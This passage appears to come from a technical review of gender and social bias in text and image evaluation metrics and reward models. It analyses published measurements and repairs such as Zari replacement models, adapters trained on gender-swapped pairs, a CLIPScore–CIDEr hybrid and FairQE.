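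| | Candidate predicted from reference | Reference predicted from candidate | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BART-base | 6.50 | 2.47 | 3.67 |
| Gender gap, BART-large | 14.17 | 3.69 | 9.47 |
| Agreement, BART-base | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.775 |
| Agreement, BART-large | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.763 |

The probability of "she" or "he" is part of the score when BART predicts the candidate, but when BART predicts the reference, the pronoun can affect the score only by making "the nurse" more or less likely.

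*BERTScore is Unfair* therefore recommends predicting the reference from the candidate. This needs no training, but compared with the usual average, it lowers agreement with raters by 0.019 with BART-large and 0.049 with BART-base. The effect varies by language pair. With BART-large, agreement falls from 0.805 to 0.569 for German to English but rises from 0.776 to 0.828 for Japanese to English. This score is also a poor check on false details that a candidate adds, since those details are never among the words to be predicted.

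The advantage does not hold for every attribute. With BART-base, the gap is larger when the model predicts the reference than when it predicts the candidate for physical appearance (8.44 against 7.59) and age (7.10 against 6.51).

### Evidence from reward models

Reward models raise the same question, because developers make them by training a pretrained language model on human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran the kind of controlled experiment that is missing for BLEURT. They trained one reward model from Llama and another from Gemma, using identical preference data and settings, and had each score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

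The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models' word probabilities already showed the same difference. It narrowed early in training but then levelled off, and it remained after about 77,000 preference pairs. With another dataset, the two models came close to each other only after roughly 100,000 pairs.

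These are differences in values, not in the treatment of social groups, so the result applies to gender bias only by analogy. But it does show that training on human judgments does not necessarily remove what a scorer learned in pretraining.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, argue that the bias comes from the preference data. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer and recorded which version a reward model preferred. A Llama 2 model trained on votes from a legal-advice forum chose the "woman" version about 90 per cent of the time. The added sentence could also outweigh the quality of the answer, since the model's accuracy was 9.2 percentage points lower when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." than when neither sentence was added.

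Kumar and colleagues trained seven language models on the forum data and found that all seven reacted strongly to the added sentences. They take this as a sign that the bias comes from the data. But the models had also been pretrained on large amounts of web text, so they could share a bias from that. The study's measure also includes comparisons with an answer that has no added sentence. The Llama 2 model preferred the "man" version to this plain answer 93 per cent of the time, so part of the average reflects a preference for any added sentence, whichever gender it names.

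Tests of image scorers give some evidence that preference data can change a bias. Cai, Qiu and colleagues found that HPSv2.0, a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences, favoured men, whereas plain CLIP did not. Abdel Magid and colleagues repeatedly adjusted an image generator's starting noise to raise a scorer's rating of the image. When they used HPS or ImageReward, which is also trained on human preferences, a classifier labelled as White more than 80 per cent of the images that had shown Black people before the adjustment. The shift was weaker with plain CLIP. The scorers differ in several respects, however, and Abdel Magid and colleagues list the images, prompts, human preferences and training method as possible sources without separating them.

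Better preference data has not removed the bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by scoring the same response under two prompts that differed only in the user's race or gender. On average, scores were 0.243 higher for the White version of the prompt and 0.236 higher for the male version. A constant shift leaves rankings unchanged, but each response also scored about 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) higher under the version of the prompt that a language model had written it for. This second difference does affect rankings, so training on these scores would teach a chatbot to tailor its answers to the user's race or gender.

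### Replacing the pretrained model

If a metric inherits its bias from its underlying model, the simplest repair is to replace the model and keep the formula. *BERTScore is Unfair* tries this with Zari, a set of models that Google released to reduce gendered associations. One version starts from BERT and continues training on Wikipedia with more dropout, which switches off a larger random part of the network at each step and makes it harder for the model to rely on narrow correlations between gender and other words. The other version is trained from scratch on Wikipedia text in which a program has swapped gender words, so that "she" and "he" appear in similar contexts.

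| Metric with BERT-large | Replacement | Gender gap | Agreement on translations | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Zari, dropout | 4.39 → 2.98 (−32%) | 0.796 → 0.797 | 0.464 → 0.440 |
| BERTScore | Zari, swapped text | 4.39 → 2.09 (−52%) | 0.796 → 0.794 | 0.464 → 0.470 |
| MoverScore | Zari, dropout | 6.68 → 3.43 (−49%) | 0.789 → 0.788 | 0.412 → 0.435 |
| MoverScore | Zari, swapped text | 6.68 → 1.86 (−72%) | 0.789 → 0.777 | 0.412 → 0.440 |

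(Agreement on translations is again the mean over ten language pairs from WMT 2020. Agreement on summaries is a Spearman correlation on REALSumm.)

This is the clearest evidence that pretraining is a source of the bias, since only the model changed and the gap fell by up to 72 per cent. The rescaling weakens this evidence a little, because a replacement model that spread the scores over a wider range would also appear to have a smaller gap.

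Average agreement hardly changes, but agreement for some language pairs changes more. With the version trained on swapped text, BERTScore's agreement falls from 0.401 to 0.289 for Polish to English and rises from 0.865 to 0.901 for Japanese to English. A developer who works with one language pair would need to check the result for that pair.

The method works only where someone has already built a less biased model. The Fudan researchers note that few exist for models such as BART, and that training one for each model and each type of bias would be expensive. The method also does not work directly for BLEURT, because BLEURT's weights changed during its own training.

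### Training adapters on swapped pairs

The researchers' second repair avoids these limits. They leave the pretrained model as it is and insert a small network, called an adapter, into each of its layers:

output = W_up × g(W_down × h) + r

Here h is the layer's hidden state, W_down compresses it, g is a simple nonlinear function, W_up expands the result, and r is the residual, a copy of earlier values that bypasses the calculation. Training changes only the adapters, so a developer can switch them on or off.

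To train them, the researchers took sentences from two public datasets and made three versions of each: the original c1, a copy c2 with the gender swapped, and a neutral reference r in which, for example, "he" becomes "person". One part of the training loss penalizes any difference between the scores of the two gendered versions:

debiasing loss = [M(c1, r) − M(c2, r)]²

A metric could reduce this loss to zero by giving every text the same score. The other part prevents that by holding the metric close to its old scores on ordinary sentence pairs (p, h):

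distillation loss = [M_old(p, h) − M_new(p, h)]²

Training minimizes the sum of a debiasing loss and a distillation loss, each a squared difference between two scores. If the gendered versions score 0.80 and 0.70, the debiasing loss is 0.01. If an ordinary pair's score has moved from 0.90 to 0.88, the distillation loss is 0.0004. Each loss used about 400,000 examples.

| Metric | Gender gap | Agreement on translations | Agreement on summaries |
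|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (BERT-large) | 4.39 → 2.69 (−39%) | 0.796 → 0.792 | 0.464 → 0.468 |
| BERTScore (BERT-base) | 8.73 → 4.21 (−52%) | 0.796 → 0.794 | 0.465 → 0.473 |
| BLEURT (BERT-base) | 29.97 → 10.46 (−65%) | 0.766 → 0.807 | – |
| BARTScore (BART-base) | 3.67 → 2.35 (−36%) | 0.775 → 0.767 | 0.325 → 0.307 |

BLEURT improves most, but its remaining gap of 10.46 is larger than BERTScore's gap with the same model before any repair. For BERTScore with BERT-large, the adapters do better than Zari's dropout version but worse than the version trained on swapped text.

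BLEURT's higher agreement with raters is surprising, because the distillation loss trains the new version to copy the old one's scores. The gain is also uneven, with agreement rising from 0.317 to 0.493 for Polish to English but falling from 0.832 to 0.758 for German to English. The paper does not explain the improvement, and it may not carry over to other data.

The adapters learn to give gender-swapped sentences equal scores against a neutral reference, and the gender test measures the same thing on new sentences, so the test favors the adapters. The version of Zari trained on swapped text has a similar advantage. Neither repair was tested on references that contain "she", where a candidate with "he" should score lower. Losing the ability to penalize this error would barely change agreement with raters, since few sentences depend on it. The distillation loss may help preserve this ability,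 because some ordinary pairs contain gender words, but it may preserve some of the old bias for the same reason.

### Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore

Qiu and colleagues repaired CLIPScore without changing its model. They added CIDEr's score to it:

hybrid score = CLIPScore(caption, image) + CIDEr(caption, references)

On the study's pictures of professions, activities and objects, the share of concepts with a significant gap between women and men fell from 54.86 per cent to zero. CIDEr compares a caption with a reference that gives the person's gender. In the example of the female doctor, the right caption scores 0.6065 and the wrong one 0.3259.

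CIDEr contributes far more to the sum than CLIPScore does. For the picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore rates the wrong caption 0.042 points higher, while CIDEr rates the right one 4.006 points higher. CIDEr would still decide the result if its weight were cut to just over a hundredth of its current value. The CIDEr values in this example seem to be on a scale ten times larger than those for the doctor, but even on the smaller scale, CIDEr's margin would be almost ten times CLIPScore's. The hybrid passes the test because CIDEr outweighs CLIPScore, which still rates the wrong caption higher.

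That preference would matter again whenever the references don't mention gender. If the reference were "a photo of a nurse at work", CIDEr would usually give both captions the same score, and CLIPScore would determine which caption scored higher. The zero also depends on how Qiu and colleagues wrote the test, since each reference is the correct caption with "a photo of" in front. Human captioners word their references in varied ways and often write "person".

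On Flickr8k captions, the hybrid of CLIPScore and CIDEr agreed with expert ratings better than either metric alone. Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, was 53.8 for the hybrid, 51.5 for CLIPScore and 43.9 for CIDEr. Combining CLIPScore with SPICE instead gave 55.1. So the hybrid is a sensible choice where good references exist, but it loses CLIPScore's main advantage of not needing them.

### FairQE

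Quality estimation (QE) has no reference translation to indicate the gender. Zaranis and colleagues called for training data that better represents women and gender-neutral language, but did not test a remedy. FairQE, by Jang and colleagues, leaves the QE metric unchanged and uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to help correct its score in four steps.

1. The language model looks for words that bear on gender. It classifies them as explicit, such as "she" or "Mrs.", or ambiguous, such as "doctor" or "colleague". If it finds none, the QE metric's score stands.
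2. It rewrites the translation in the other genders, including a neutral version where possible, by changing only the gendered words.
3. The QE metric scores the original and every variant. The language model also scores the original, with instructions that gender must not affect the score if the source is ambiguous and that a wrong gender counts as an error if the source is explicit.
4. A formula combines the two scores and gives the language model more weight when the QE metric appears more biased.

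The formula needs two measures of bias. For ambiguous words, b_amb is the highest QE score among the versions minus the lowest. For explicit words, b_exp is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores the right one, or zero if it does not. Then:

B = 5 × b_amb + 5 × b_exp

w = B / (1 + B)

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × QE score

Suppose a QE metric gives 0.85 to the masculine translation of an ambiguous sentence and 0.83 to the feminine one, with no neutral version. b_amb is 0.02, B is 0.1, and w, the language model's weight, is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09. If the language model gives both translations 0.85, the masculine score stays at 0.85 and the feminine score rises to 0.09 × 0.85 + 0.91 × 0.83, or about 0.832, so about nine-tenths of the gap remains. The language model's weight reaches one half only when the QE metric's scores for the two versions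 differ by 0.2.

The published improvements are larger than this example suggests. The table shows the average feminine-to-masculine ratio over six languages for FairQE with CometKiwi 22 and for versions with parts removed.

| Version | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 alone | 0.9851 |
| Language model's score alone | 0.9832 |
| FairQE without the rewritten variants | 0.9899 |
| Full FairQE | 0.9936 |

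The language model's score alone is no fairer than CometKiwi's, despite the instruction to ignore gender. Oddly, combining the two scores gives a ratio closer to 1 than either gives alone. If both translations in a pair received the same weight w, their combined ratio would lie between the ratios of the two separate scores. The average ratio can still exceed both if the formula tends to give more weight to whichever score is fairer for a particular pair, as Jang and colleagues intended, but also if it simply gives feminine translations a larger boost.

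The paper's example of a failure shows such a boost. The source mentions "adventurers", and CometKiwi gives the masculine Spanish translation 0.7605 and the feminine one 0.7467. The language model gives both 95 out of 100 but detects a gender cue only in the feminine translation, probably because Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. The feminine score therefore rises to 0.8420, while the masculine one does not change. These figures imply a weight of about 0.47 and a spread of about 0.18 between the versions, far more than the 0.014 between feminine and masculine. The spread is probably this wide because a neutral variant has a very low QE score.

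It is unclear how often this happens, but in four of the six languages the standard deviation of the ratio was slightly higher with FairQE than with CometKiwi 22 alone. In Spanish, for instance, the average rose from 0.983 to 0.995 and the standard deviation from 0.033 to 0.035. If FairQE had made the scores within each pair more equal, the standard deviation should have fallen. Some of the improvement in the average may come from pairs that now favour the feminine offsetting pairs that still favour the masculine. With CometKiwi 23 XL, the German average rose past 1, from 0.991 to 1.022.

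When the source states the gender, FairQE raises CometKiwi 22's accuracy from 55.3 to 74.0 per cent in Hindi, from 95.0 to 97.3 in Arabic and from 99.2 to 99.7 in German. MetricX 24 XL still does better in Hindi without correction, at 78.9 per cent. Gender-neutral translations gain little from FairQE. The ratio of their scores to those of gendered translations rises by less than 0.001 in Spanish and remains below 1 in all three languages tested.

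FairQE also agrees with human ratings better than CometKiwi 22 does. On English–German translations from WMT 2023, it scores 0.812 on the contest's average of several agreement measures, compared with 0.743 for CometKiwi 22. This gain probably comes from the language model and has little to do with gender, because GEMBA-MQM, which uses the same model, reaches 0.830 on its own. A developer who can use the language model therefore has to choose between GEMBA-MQM's slightly better agreement and FairQE's smaller masculine preference.

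Mistakes in the first step are common. For German test pairs with an ambiguous source, the language model classified 67 per cent correctly, called 22 per cent explicit and found no cue in the other 11 per cent. The average ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.01 in every group, so Jang and colleagues consider the effect small. They used only OpenAI models, and results could differ with others.

Like the adapters, FairQE has mainly been tested on data similar to those its own method uses. It rewrites translations by changing gendered words, and most of the fairness tests compare translations that differ only in those words. The English–German contest data contain ordinary machine translations, but the study measured only agreement with raters on them. It did not use FairQE to filter training data or choose among drafts, where a masculine preference has practical effects. Cost could limit its use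 for filtering. At the reported $0.095 per 100 sentences, scoring 100 million sentence pairs would cost about $95,000.
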